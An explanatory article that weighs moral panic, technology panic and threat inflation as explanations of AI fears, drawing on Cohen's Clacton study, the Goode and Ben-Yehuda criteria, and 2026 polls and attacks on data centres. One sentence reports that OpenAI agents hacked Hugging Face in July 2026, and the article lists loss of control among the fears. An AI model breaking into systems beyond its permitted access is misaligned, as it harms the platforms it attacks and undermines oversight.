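# Moral panic, technology panic and threat inflation as explanations of AI fears

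## What are the three framings, and which fears do they address?

Moral panic, technology panic and threat inflation are three explanations that sceptics offer for the widespread fear of artificial intelligence (AI). According to all three, the fear is larger than the danger and comes mainly from newspapers and campaigners, from a public not yet used to a new tool, or from leaders who gain from alarm. All three ideas are older than the current debate about AI. Sociologists in Britain began to speak of moral panics in the late 1960s, while studying the outcry over drugs and teenage subcultures. Advocates of light regulation drew the idea of a technology panic from the history of inventions such as the phonograph. Threat inflation comes from the study of foreign policy, and the 2003 Iraq war popularised the term.

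Fear of AI grew quickly once ordinary people could use the technology. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. By the time Grady and Castro argued that a panic was under way, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), more than 25,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Three years later, the protest had reached local politics. Luccioni and LaCroix describe marches in India, Britain and France, students who boo any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies, and temporary halts to data centre construction in places including New York state and Thailand, in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026).

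### Three accounts of excessive fear

In sociology, a moral panic is an episode in which people come to see some condition, person or group as a threat to society's values and react far more strongly than the harm warrants. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied a typical case, the public reaction to minor disorder involving the Mods and Rockers, two British youth styles whose followers scuffled at the seaside town of Clacton over Easter 1964. They threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. On the Monday, every national newspaper but one gave the story a leading report, with the *Daily Telegraph* using the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". A few days later, an assistant editor at the *Daily Mirror* admitted in conversation that the affair had been "a little over-reported". In Cohen's account, the media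 and moral entrepreneurs (people or bodies that campaign to make others recognise something as a threat) turn an untidy event into a simple story with a folk devil, a figure whom the public can blame.

A technology panic, or technopanic, is an intense reaction to a new technology or medium that observers judge excessive. The idea circulates mostly in technology policy. Grady and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, use the phonograph as one of their main cases. Thomas Edison invented it in 1877, and a year later *The New York Times* warned that nobody would dare to speak freely at home near one. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz, which records had carried into the home, for suicides, murder and bodily ailments. The American musicians' union feared for its members' jobs and in 1942 forbade them to make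 records, though a survey of 796 radio stations that year found that records already filled 55.9 per cent of music airtime. In this framing, the fear comes from novelty. People fear a tool they do not know, threatened industries and professional critics play on that fear, news outlets join in, and the alarm fades as use spreads. Grady and Castro divide this cycle into four stages. Novelty does not fully explain their example, however. The union gave up its ban in return for royalties, so at least part of the musicians' grievance was an ordinary dispute over money, and Grady and Castro themselves allow that the composer John Philip Sousa, an early critic of recorded music, had raised a legitimate question about intellectual property.

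Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. The typical case is the US government's argument for invading Iraq. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four claims the George W. Bush administration made in 2002 and 2003: that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to acquiring nuclear weapons, and that he had chemical and biological weapons he could use against Americans. Virtually none of this held up, and most of the information needed to debunk it was available before the war. Kaufmann argues that the administration still won the argument partly because it controlled the intelligence agencies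 and could publicise favourable analyses while suppressing contrary ones. Threat inflation therefore works because elites have information that their audience cannot easily check, and Kaufmann proposes four markers for distinguishing abuse of this advantage from ordinary caution.

These accounts are harder to combine than their shared use against AI fears suggests. A technology panic spreads among people who know too little about the tool, whereas threat inflation starts with people who know more than their audience. A moral panic also requires a villain, while people can fear an unfamiliar machine without blaming anyone.

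Scholars also disagree about whether threat inflation has to be deliberate. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses "threat inflation" only for people who knowingly exaggerate, and "threat emphasis" for those who sincerely believe the danger is massive. Thrall and Cramer leave the motive open, so on their definition someone can inflate a threat without lying. They report that realists in international relations attribute much apparent inflation to leaders who plan for the worst because they cannot know what an adversary intends. Thrall and Cramer's wider definition is probably more useful for AI, since outsiders can seldom establish what a company head or a campaigner privately believes.

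### The fears in play

People who say that they are afraid of AI may have any of at least eight things in mind:

- Job loss. More than 100,000 US job cuts in 2026 came with AI as the stated reason, according to a count that Luccioni and LaCroix cite, though an employer's stated reason is not always the real one.
- Cheating and deskilling. Students hand in a chatbot's work as their own, and people lose skills that they no longer practise.
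- Misinformation. False text, images and video become cheap to make. In 2023 a co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, expected ChatGPT to be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation the internet had seen.
- Harm to children from chatbots. A child comes to depend on an artificial companion, withdraws from other people or receives encouragement to self-harm.
- Data centres. They strain local electricity and water supplies, and some operators burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.
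- Misuse for cyberattack or weapons. Criminals or states use AI to break into computer systems or to develop biological or chemical weapons.
- Loss of control. AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended and people cannot stop them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. The term catastrophic AI risk covers this fear together with the deadliest forms of misuse.
- Losing a race with China. A rival state gets the most capable systems first.

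These fears call for very different evidence. A town can meter the water and electricity that a data centre uses, but nobody can measure a loss of control over systems that do not exist yet. Both sides did get a concrete case to argue about in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix treat the incident as a failure of corporate security that talk of "rogue" AI helps to excuse. Others may see it as an early instance of the loss of control they fear.

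Fear of China is also the only one of the eight fears that is a reason to develop AI faster, rather than to restrict it or slow it down. Grady and Castro, who attribute panic to others, appeal to this fear themselves when they argue that a pause would only allow adversaries to push ahead. Rosenberg, by contrast, treats US politics about China as a present-day example of persuasion by fear, while granting that China poses an immense challenge.

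Even so, critics often apply one label to all these fears. Grady and Castro list headlines about the death of the college essay, the hijacking of democracy and a rogue AI that "could kill everyone" together as sensational coverage, and explain them all by a single cycle. They do treat some worries as grounded in actual risks, including those about new cybersecurity threats and intellectual property. Luccioni and LaCroix instead count energy use, pollution, labour exploitation and the taking of creative work among the real harms, and regard talk of catastrophe as the panic that distracts from them. Both pairs agree that there is an AI panic but disagree about which fears belong to it.

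Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" refers to no single thing, and that people move from a claim about one system to a claim about another without noticing. Their point also applies to sceptical explanations of AI fears. The history of the phonograph may give some reason for calm about musicians' jobs, but it has little bearing on whether a language model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

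Each of the three framings combines an explanation of how the fear of AI arose with a judgment that the fear is excessive. The explanation does not establish the judgment. Tracing the fear to particular newspapers, campaigners or donors would not show that it is mistaken. Concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. A man may believe that his house is on fire only because a habitual liar told him so, and the house may still be burning. Judging whether the fear of AI is excessive requires an independent estimate of the danger.

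Most writers who use these framings accept that the fears they describe may have a real basis. In his introduction to the 2002 edition of his book, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it does not exist. Using the label does imply that the thing has been exaggerated, compared with either more reliable sources or more serious problems. Grady and Castro grant that people in the past had legitimate concerns, and that a harm that never came may have been a real risk to which society and markets adapted. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the apocalyptic view of AI to LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It says of the forum's members, who had worried about AI for years, "That does not make them wrong".

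At least one specialist in moral panics changed his mind after checking the evidence. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) recounts how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on the subject, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet. He believed such material was rare on the web, but he could not establish how much there was from his knowledge of panics in general. He found a substantial amount, much of it worse than most people imagine, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

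The same rule applies to the sceptics. A company's wish to sell AI, or a think tank's dislike of regulation, might explain why its staff are calm, but they could still be right.

An explanation of this kind can still usefully reduce how much a belief's popularity counts as evidence for it. Widespread fear of a thing is ordinarily some reason to think it dangerous, because such fear is more likely where there is a danger than where there is none. The strength of that reason depends on the ratio of those two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance that a particular AI danger is serious at 20 per cent. She thinks public alarm would arise with a probability of 90 per cent if the danger were serious and 30 per cent if it were not. When she sees the alarm, she should raise her estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. If she then becomes convinced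 that the press and campaigners would have produced such alarm with a probability of 80 per cent even without a serious danger, her estimate should be only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 per cent.

Her estimate has lost nearly all the support that came from popularity. It falls back towards the 20 per cent she started with but stays above it, because she has learned only about newspapers, not AI.

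This discount is larger the more loosely the alarm follows the danger. Garland credits the study of moral panics with discovering that public reaction can develop independently of the problem that prompted it, but he also warns that most reactions have some real trigger, which cruder analyses overlook. If alarm rises and falls with actual harm, showing how the media spread it gives little reason to discount it.

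The discount also applies only to opinions based on other people's opinions, as many of those recorded in polls and petitions are. Test results, incident reports and arguments are no weaker when the person presenting them has something to gain, though that motive is a reason to check them. The administration's wish for war was good reason to distrust its claims about Iraq, but showing that they were weak took separate evidence, such as an October 2002 intelligence estimate, cited by Kaufmann, that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction.

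| Framing | Who exaggerates | Why | How it ends | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral panic | News media, politicians and moral campaigners | They see shared values under threat, and outrage attracts an audience | Attention moves on, sometimes leaving new laws behind | An independent estimate puts the harm on the same scale as the reaction |
| Technology panic | Critics, threatened industries and news media, before a public new to the tool | Unfamiliarity, together with the money and attention that alarm brings | Fear fades as people use the technology | Fear keeps growing with use, or the predicted harms arrive |
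| Threat inflation | Leaders and officials who know more than their audience | To win support for a policy, or from worst-case thinking | Often slowly: leaders find it hard to play down a threat once they have played it up, as Rosenberg notes | Disinterested experts who see the same evidence reach similar estimates |

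## How does moral panic theory work?

Cohen wrote mostly about how newspapers, hoteliers, policemen and magistrates reacted to teenagers fighting at the seaside, and little about why the teenagers fought, because he thought that a reaction to rule-breaking has causes of its own. He divided the reaction into stages taken from research on floods and tornadoes: a warning, the impact, an "inventory" in which people take stock of what happened, and then the longer reaction. But he noted that publicity and heavy policing can bring more young people to the beach looking for trouble, whereas the reaction to one flood doesn't affect whether another comes.

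### From the beach to the courtroom

The disorder at Clacton was minor. Easter Sunday 1964 was the coldest for eighty years, shopkeepers were short of customers, and bored teenagers heard rumours that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. Police arrested 97 people but charged only 24, about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. Other charges included stealing half a pint of petrol and obtaining an ice cream by fraud. Local authorities put the damage at £513. Cohen still calls the two days unpleasant and sometimes frightening, and 23 of the 24 people charged had previous convictions.

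Cohen divides the newspaper coverage that followed into exaggeration, prediction and symbolisation. Reporters wrote of sieges and orgies of destruction, and if one boat had overturned, the report said "boats". When Margate magistrates fined a boy £75 that Whitsun, he told them he would pay by cheque. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account, but in 1968 someone at a magistrates' conference still repeated the story to Cohen as evidence that fines had no effect on these affluent hooligans.

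Almost every report also assumed that the trouble would return. Papers printed threats of revenge "next time". When nothing happened at Hastings in 1965, the *Daily Mirror* still ran a report, headlined "Hastings – Without Them". The word "Mod", once the name of a style of dress, came to mean a delinquent. Eventually a scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to provoke hostility.

After this, people were quick to suspect Mods and Rockers of causing trouble. Police in Stamford Hill, London, answered a false alarm and explained that the public was "a bit jumpy". When three boys drowned from an overturned punt at Reading, the *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Mods and Rockers See Three Drown", although the youths on the bank had been as peaceful as everyone else there.

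The campaigners were mostly local people who ran a business or held public office. They directed much of their pressure at beatniks, who slept on the beaches. A few weeks before Clacton, Brighton's chief constable had said the beatniks were no nuisance at all. Now hotel and guest-house associations in Bournemouth and Great Yarmouth wanted them out of town, councillors suggested hosing them off the beach, and a local MP called for a total ban on beach sleeping. In Cohen's view, such a campaign needs a value to appeal to, someone who takes the initiative, and access to people with power.

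The police called in reinforcements, some by air, and tried new methods. In Southend they confiscated youths' belts, and the chief constable said that keeping their trousers up was their own problem. In Brighton at Whitsun 1964, they rounded up the Mods and Rockers near the beach and marched them to the railway station. Police overtime that weekend cost £2,000, while the damage came to about £400. These figures don't show whether the police overreacted, since their presence may have kept the damage down. But over four bank holidays in 1965 and 1966, Brighton spent £13,000 more than normal on police overtime, and Cohen reports that operations stayed on the same scale even when the trouble was clearly dying out.

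The courts were harsher still. At Margate the magistrate George Simpson called the defendants "sawdust Caesars" and presided over hearings that ended in thirty fines of £50. Young people in one Margate sample took home an average of £11 a week. At Brighton in 1965 magistrates refused bail as a matter of principle, and two juveniles spent eleven days in prison before being fined £5 each for obstruction. At least eighteen people won appeals against wrongful arrest or excessive sentences.

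By the time Cohen published, the Mods and Rockers had almost vanished from public attention, but some of the methods used against them were still in use. In 1970 Southend police were still confiscating belts, now from skinheads. Cohen later admitted that his explanations of why panics end, such as boredom or discredited warnings, were guesswork. He also came to think the weakest part of the book was the link it drew between the panic and the young people's later behaviour. His evidence that the press exaggerated is much stronger, because he could check the reports against arrest records, damage estimates and his own observations.

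### Five criteria, and how to measure disproportion

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in *Moral Panics* (1994), which Garland calls the standard text. Their "attributional model" has five criteria:

- Concern. People become more worried about some conduct or event, and the worry shows in polls, news coverage or proposed laws.
- Hostility. They blame an identifiable group, which becomes the folk devil.
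- Consensus. Agreement that the threat is real and that this group is responsible is widespread, though not necessarily universal.
- Disproportion. The reaction is larger than an independent estimate of the danger would justify.
- Volatility. The alarm arises suddenly and may fade just as fast.

A sensible public facing a real and growing danger could meet most of these criteria. Only disproportion implies that people have made a mistake, so most of the argument is about how to establish that a reaction is disproportionate.

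Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest several indicators of disproportion, one of which is that campaigners or newspapers exaggerate their figures or make them up. Cohen gives a hypothetical case: if about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, talk of a country flooded with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. He also gives a real example of an unfounded story. After two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, newspapers linked the killing to the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Police later checked the families' homes and rental records and found no sign that the boys had watched it or anything like it.

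Another indicator is that people ignore other dangers that do as much harm or more. After a school shooting, for example, experts point out that many more children die at home than in the classroom, though Cohen remarks that this seldom helps.

Attention may also rise or fall while the harm does not. Garland describes the outcry in Britain in February 2007 after a series of fatal shootings in London, when police figures showed murder and gun crime falling. But he adds in a footnote that murders had increased over the previous two decades. Whether the reaction meets this indicator therefore depends on the period chosen for comparison.

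All these indicators work best for harm that people can count. Cohen rightly insists that forecasts are open to scrutiny too, but scrutinizing a forecast often leads to a dispute about assumptions rather than a figure that both sides accept.

Garland thinks the checklist leaves out two essential features of a moral panic. People question their society's values, and they treat the offence as a symptom of something wider. After the London shootings, for example, the Conservative politician Alan Duncan complained that Britain also had the most asthma sufferers, the worst linguists and the fewest organ donors. If the checklist omits these features, almost any exaggerated fear could count as a moral panic.

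Recent writing on technology often uses a looser version of the theory. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT, starts from the five criteria and also draws on the idea of a cycle in which panics recur with each new technology. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) defines moral panic about AI by disproportion and volatility alone, so its definition doesn't require a folk devil.

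### Who starts a panic?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguish three accounts of how moral panics start. In the grassroots account, ordinary people are already anxious, and newspapers and politicians express a fear that they did not create. In the elite-engineered account, a powerful group deliberately stirs up fear to distract the public from problems it does not want to solve. In the interest-group account, organizations such as police forces, professional associations, campaign groups and newspapers start the panic, and may gain money, status or a moral victory from it.

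Garland classes Clacton as a grassroots panic, but Cohen's evidence is more mixed. Residents in his small Brighton survey were more likely than outsiders to call the events terrible or annoying. But the local people he talked to had a more realistic view of the events than the press did, and the hoteliers who campaigned had businesses to protect. Some interest groups even want to be the target of a panic. Garland cites Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton's finding that producers of Acid House records tried to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy to get free publicity.

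Timing can help separate these accounts. If surveys show that people were worried before the campaign and coverage began, the fear probably came from the grassroots.

Stuart Hall and four colleagues offered a more political explanation in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the alarm over "mugging", or street robbery, in England in the 1970s. They argued that the British state was losing authority, and that fear of young black muggers diverted attention from this structural problem to an easier target. Police chiefs, judges and editors described the threat in nearly identical terms, the public adopted those terms, and public opinion then looked like an independent demand for tougher measures. This explanation resembles the elite-engineered account but does not require a plot. Garland stresses that Hall and his colleagues allowed for conflicting interests within the state and the media,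 and tried to explain how a single view emerged from them.

Garland admires the book and credits it with foreseeing Britain's drift towards a "law and order" society. That success supports the theory less than it seems to, because recorded crime kept rising in those years and could have led to harsher policing without any diversion. Garland also reports the sociologist Paul Rock's criticism that studies of moral panic often fail to show that the deeper anxieties they describe existed or caused the outcry. Cohen objects to the related idea that separate panics have given way to a permanent one, which he considers a contradiction in terms because panics are by definition temporary.

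### Objections and replies

The criminologist P. J. Waddington criticised the mugging study in 1986. He disputed its robbery statistics, but his more general objection was that a claim of "disproportion" contains a hidden value judgement. No formula determines how much alarm a given number of robberies deserves, so an analyst who calls the alarm excessive may only be saying that he would have been less alarmed himself.

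Cohen accepts that nobody can rank all forms of suffering on an exact scale, and that some judgements of proportion depend on a prior commitment to goals such as human rights. But he maintains that the factual claims inside a panic can still be true or false, and that basic research can usually settle which. Garland similarly argues that researchers can measure rates of conduct, material damage and even the size of a risk, but that disagreement over what deserves moral condemnation is largely unavoidable. Their reply keeps the concept but narrows it, because a sociologist can show that a newspaper inflated the number of robberies but not that people are wrong to be outraged by one.

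The history of the mugging debate gives Waddington's objection some force. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, later led a group of left-wing criminologists who urged their colleagues to "take crime seriously". By then, many colleagues had spent years dismissing public fear of crime as a media creation while recorded crime rose.

McRobbie and Thornton argued in 1995 that the theory was out of date because folk devils could now defend themselves in public. In 1964 a few newspapers and a fairly united establishment could speak for society, and the teenagers at Clacton had no way to reply. Since then, media outlets have multiplied, activists and rival experts defend the accused, and politicians and businesses use the language of panic so routinely that it hardly signals an emergency. Cohen replies that some events still stand out, such as the Bulger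 murder, which was neither a daily occurrence nor a familiar story.

Cohen also describes a case that supports his critics. A public inquiry into the 1993 racist murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, condemned institutional racism in the police, and several ingredients of a panic were present. In Cohen's view, no panic followed, partly because a panic needs a weak enemy, and the police were powerful enough to deflect blame and had conservative newspapers on their side. Garland concludes that many present-day disputes are closer to "culture wars", in which groups of comparable strength fight over whose way of life is better. If so, the consensus criterion has become harder to meet, and older cases such as Clacton are an uncertain guide to newer ones.

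Sheldon Ungar objected in 2001 that moral panics differ from the fears of what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called the "risk society", a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science create, such as nuclear accidents. Moral panics usually target the supposed moral failings of people with little power, whereas risk-society disputes involve many interest groups arguing over scientific claims that are hard to resolve. The damage from a nuclear accident also doesn't depend on whether anyone disapproves of the operators.

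Garland thinks Ungar overdraws the contrast, because fears about health and survival often end in criticism of how people live. Cohen gives the example of AIDS, which was plainly a biological disease, though much of the reaction to it concerned the morals of gay men. But he does not consider the British alarm over "mad cow disease" a moral panic, since people treated it mainly as a technical question. For him, a panic is moral because it assigns blame. On this view a fear can be excessive without being a moral panic, so a sceptic who shows that a hazard has been overstated must still identify a folk devil before calling the fear a moral panic.

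Garland's own objection is ethical. Outsiders apply the label to people who would reject it, and it always disparages them a little. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked several specialists, including Goode, whether the reaction was a moral panic. All of them declined to call it one, although they noted that it fitted the model in most respects. They declined partly because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow, but Garland thinks the main reason was that they were reluctant to debunk people's fears when there had been so many victims. A few years later, other scholars did call the reaction a moral panic.

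The evidence about the danger improved in those years, but it also became emotionally easier to call the danger exaggerated. If scholars mostly apply the label "moral panic" to alarms they do not share, published lists of moral panics are a biased sample and make public alarm look less reliable than it is.

Cohen saw some of this problem himself and granted that scholars had applied the concept mostly to conservative outrage. He did not take the label to imply that the danger was imaginary. He also wrote about the opposite failure, denial, in which people claim that nothing happened, that it was not what it seemed, or that it was justified. He even wanted to encourage "something like moral panics" about massacres and torture, which the media often ignored. Garland replies that "panic" is the wrong word for a justified response, and points out that the sociology of moral reaction has no category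 for one. Yet calling a reaction disproportionate requires some idea of what a proportionate reaction would have been.

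## Does concern about AI meet the five criteria of a moral panic?

Researchers can check all of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria except disproportion without deciding how dangerous AI is. The other four (concern, hostility, consensus and volatility) describe the reaction to AI, which researchers can study through surveys, news archives and police reports. In 2023, when commentators first predicted a panic over ChatGPT, the signs of one were weak. By late 2026 concern was plain and a few people had turned violent, but they had picked very different enemies.

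### Concern

Dubèl and colleagues directly tested whether worry about ChatGPT was growing in the Netherlands. Their preregistered hypotheses were that, if a panic was forming, newspapers would cover ChatGPT more often and more negatively over time, and the public would come to expect it to have a larger and worse effect on society. They also expected the people who saw the most negative coverage to be the most pessimistic.

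The researchers collected 2,056 news items mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023. Software translated each sentence containing the word "ChatGPT" into English and classed it as negative, neutral or positive towards the chatbot. Its classifications agreed fairly well with those of a human coder on a sample of 100 sentences. An item's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. The researchers compared each outlet with itself from month to month, so that an outlet whose coverage was usually negative would not distort the trend.

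Coverage grew at first and then declined, falling slightly over the whole period. The average tone did not change, but negative sentences became somewhat rarer and neutral ones more common.

A panel of Dutch adults answered the survey's questions about ChatGPT in four rounds. Those who had heard of ChatGPT rated its likely effect on society on two seven-point scales, one from no effect to a large effect and the other from worse to better.

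| Survey round (2023) | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (7 = large) | Direction of effect (7 = better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues conclude from a regression on these answers that people came to expect ChatGPT's impact to be smaller and slightly better. The regression predicts each answer partly from the same person's previous answer, so the first round supplies only starting values and the trend covers the later three. The raw averages show a less clear trend. Between the first round and the last, the average expected impact rose by more than a quarter of a point, while opinion on whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse dipped in the spring and then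 returned to where it had started. The averages also include people who first heard of ChatGPT between rounds, which may explain some of the movement. Either way, respondents were mildly pessimistic at the beginning and no more so at the end.

The study also linked the two sets of data by multiplying how often each respondent read each outlet by the amount and tone of that outlet's coverage in the four weeks before the survey. News helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the predicted share who would hear of it by the next round was 54 per cent for people with fairly high exposure and 45 per cent for people with fairly low exposure. But exposure to negative coverage had no significant effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society worse. This fits poorly with the usual assumption that newspapers spread alarm to their readers, though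 Dubèl and colleagues point out that they could not observe what newspapers do during a panic, because they did not find one.

The study covers one country, one product and ten months, and it ended well before companies put AI agents into wide use. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and they described their news habits only once. The study could also miss coverage of catastrophic risk. An article about human extinction that mentioned ChatGPT only as background could count as neutral in tone, and one that mentioned only "AI" would not be included. The results are therefore good evidence against a Dutch panic over ChatGPT in 2023, but limited evidence about fear of AI in general.

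Dubèl and colleagues also consider that a panic may not have happened yet. Earlier technology panics mostly concerned children, and few children were using chatbots heavily in 2023.

Polish writing from the same months was similar. In *Will Chat GPT take our jobs?*, Sobiech-Buzała searched press articles and tweets for the themes of moral panic. In a large collection of Polish news feeds, "AI" and the Polish term for it occurred 59,647 times, compared with 37,115 for "Putin", even though there was a war in neighbouring Ukraine. But the most common adjectives in the press articles included "new", "different" and "human". Writers often described the chatbot as if it were a person but did not usually make it a villain, and they rarely mentioned the threat of a "new authoritarianism". Users on X seemed pleased when the chatbot got something wrong. Sobiech-Buzała found some panic themes but concluded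 that the discussion as a whole showed moderate unease that had reasons behind it.

The language of moral panic is much easier to find than evidence that a panic exists. *The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a conference abstract, sorts 173 comments under a YouTube video called "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?" into categories from moral panic theory. It classes 45 comments as "folk devil" and 50 as "subsidence", meaning they calmed the discussion, more than half of them by joking. It also reports that 29 per cent of comments perceive AI as a threat, but the count it gives is 30, which is 17 per cent of 173.

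Such a study could not show a panic even if its figures were correct. The viewers had chosen a video about AI and crime, and its title prompted them to discuss that subject. Without earlier comments or comments on another subject to compare these with, researchers cannot tell whether they show more alarm than usual. Researchers who use categories taken from the theory will also tend to find what the theory describes, since a complaint about almost anything contains a threat and someone to blame.

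American evidence is more favourable to the panic account, and the concern criterion is met at least in the United States. Concern about AI rose in Pew Research Center polls between 2021 and 2023, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite recent polls in which most US citizens oppose the expansion of data centres. State and local authorities have responded with temporary bans on construction.

People may still be concerned about the wrong things, if Luccioni and LaCroix are right that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. An experiment could test this by showing some people stories about catastrophe and others stories about something else, then asking both groups how much they worry about present harms such as surveillance or pollution. The protests of 2026 are indirect evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which warnings of catastrophe leave people unconcerned about anything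 else. Large numbers of people organised over electricity, water and noise after years of well-publicised warnings about extinction, though they might have organised sooner without those warnings.

### Hostility

Some of the anger in 2026 led to crimes. In early April, days after an Indianapolis city councillor argued for data centre construction at a local meeting, someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The councillor was unharmed. Police called the shooting isolated, but Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) places it in a series of attacks that included setting fire to Waymo driverless taxis.

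On 10 April an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was injured. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Authorities said he had written about the risk AI poses to humanity and had travelled to the city to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Local News Matters reports that officers found a document, allegedly written by him, that called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

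In September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to police cited in Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. One slogan was "Burn the data centers". The vandalism took place the night before a large AI summit got fully under way in the city. On 6 November, more than 100 activists occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam and climbed its cranes. Police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. Mint's *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests* describes the occupation as part of a campaign with protests planned in 16 countries.

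These events share no folk devil. The document in the Altman case named executives and investors, the Indianapolis gunman shot at a local politician's house, and the Amsterdam protesters were protesting against a building. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, placards at other protests show killer robots, some resembling the Terminator, beside surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. They think the panic is aimed at a fictional machine with powers that no product has. The YouTube commenters mostly blamed people, with 33 comments holding programmers, designers, users or technology companies responsible for crimes committed with AI. In 1964 newspaper readers could recognise the folk devil by his scooter. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is probably a building, the data centre, rather than a group of people.

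AI companies are also unlikely folk devils if Cohen was right that a panic needs a weak enemy. Microsoft could answer the protesters through a spokesperson, and the police cleared the site. In some respects the protesters resemble Cohen's Mods and Rockers more than the companies do. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) used "ransack" for an attack that police described as smashed windows and graffiti, and introduced it with a reference to "anxiety over an AI doomsday", but the slogan was about data centres. Luccioni photographed other graffiti on a Montreal window that declared "social war on the smart city" next to the anarchist circled A, which does not sound like fear of extinction either.

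Police have also monitored lawful critics. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a document that shows Philadelphia officers scanning social media for posts against AI data centres. The comparison with 1964 is limited, since a gunman and an arsonist are much more dangerous than boys throwing stones on a beach, and police have reason to look for the next attacker. But in Cohen's account the authorities act against the people the public fears, while the Philadelphia police were watching people who were themselves afraid or angry.

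Concern about AI only partly meets the hostility criterion. Some people hate AI companies or their leaders, but a handful of crimes is not enough evidence of how widely the public shares that feeling, and people blame too many different targets for a recognisable villain to emerge.

### Consensus

Opposition to data centres comes closest to a consensus. Luccioni and LaCroix call it one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States. But according to HeadTopics' *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*, the election brought in a wave of Democrats who had promised to clamp down on data centres, so opposition among candidates was less evenly split between the parties than "bipartisan" suggests.

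But people can oppose the same data centre for unrelated reasons. Campaigners in Europe object that the sites strain electricity and water supplies, make noise and create few jobs. NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026) quotes Nathan Timmer, of the group behind the Amsterdam occupation, telling a broadcaster that the site would serve only "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. Pro-Palestinian activists joined him. A resident may dislike the hum of cooling fans without agreeing with Timmer or thinking that AI itself is dangerous.

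Political leaders agree less with the protesters. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, has argued that Europe needs more data centres, while warning about higher electricity bills and environmental damage. Owen Espley, who coordinates the European campaign, describes a "gulf" between the public and politicians who believe the hype. He has an interest in saying so, but many politicians do want to build data centres, whereas in a classic moral panic politicians and magistrates compete to condemn the threat.

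Specialists disagree about more basic matters. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and again in 2023. It found continuing disputes over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a mind, and over whether to slow development down or speed it up. Deciding who is responsible for the effects of AI was one of the main difficulties people faced. The study maps these disputes but does not measure how many people take each side. Still, it is hard to see a consensus about a threat when specialists disagree about what AI is.

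Concern also differs between countries. American concern was rising in 2023, while the Dutch and Polish studies found only mild unease. In the autumn of 2026, more than 1,000 people demonstrated against data centres in Milan and about 100 in Warsaw, but only a dozen gathered outside Berlin. Turnout is a crude measure of opinion because it depends heavily on local organisers, but a continent-wide panic would probably have drawn larger crowds.

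Opposition to data centres in the United States roughly meets the criterion, but the fear that AI will escape human control does not.

### Volatility

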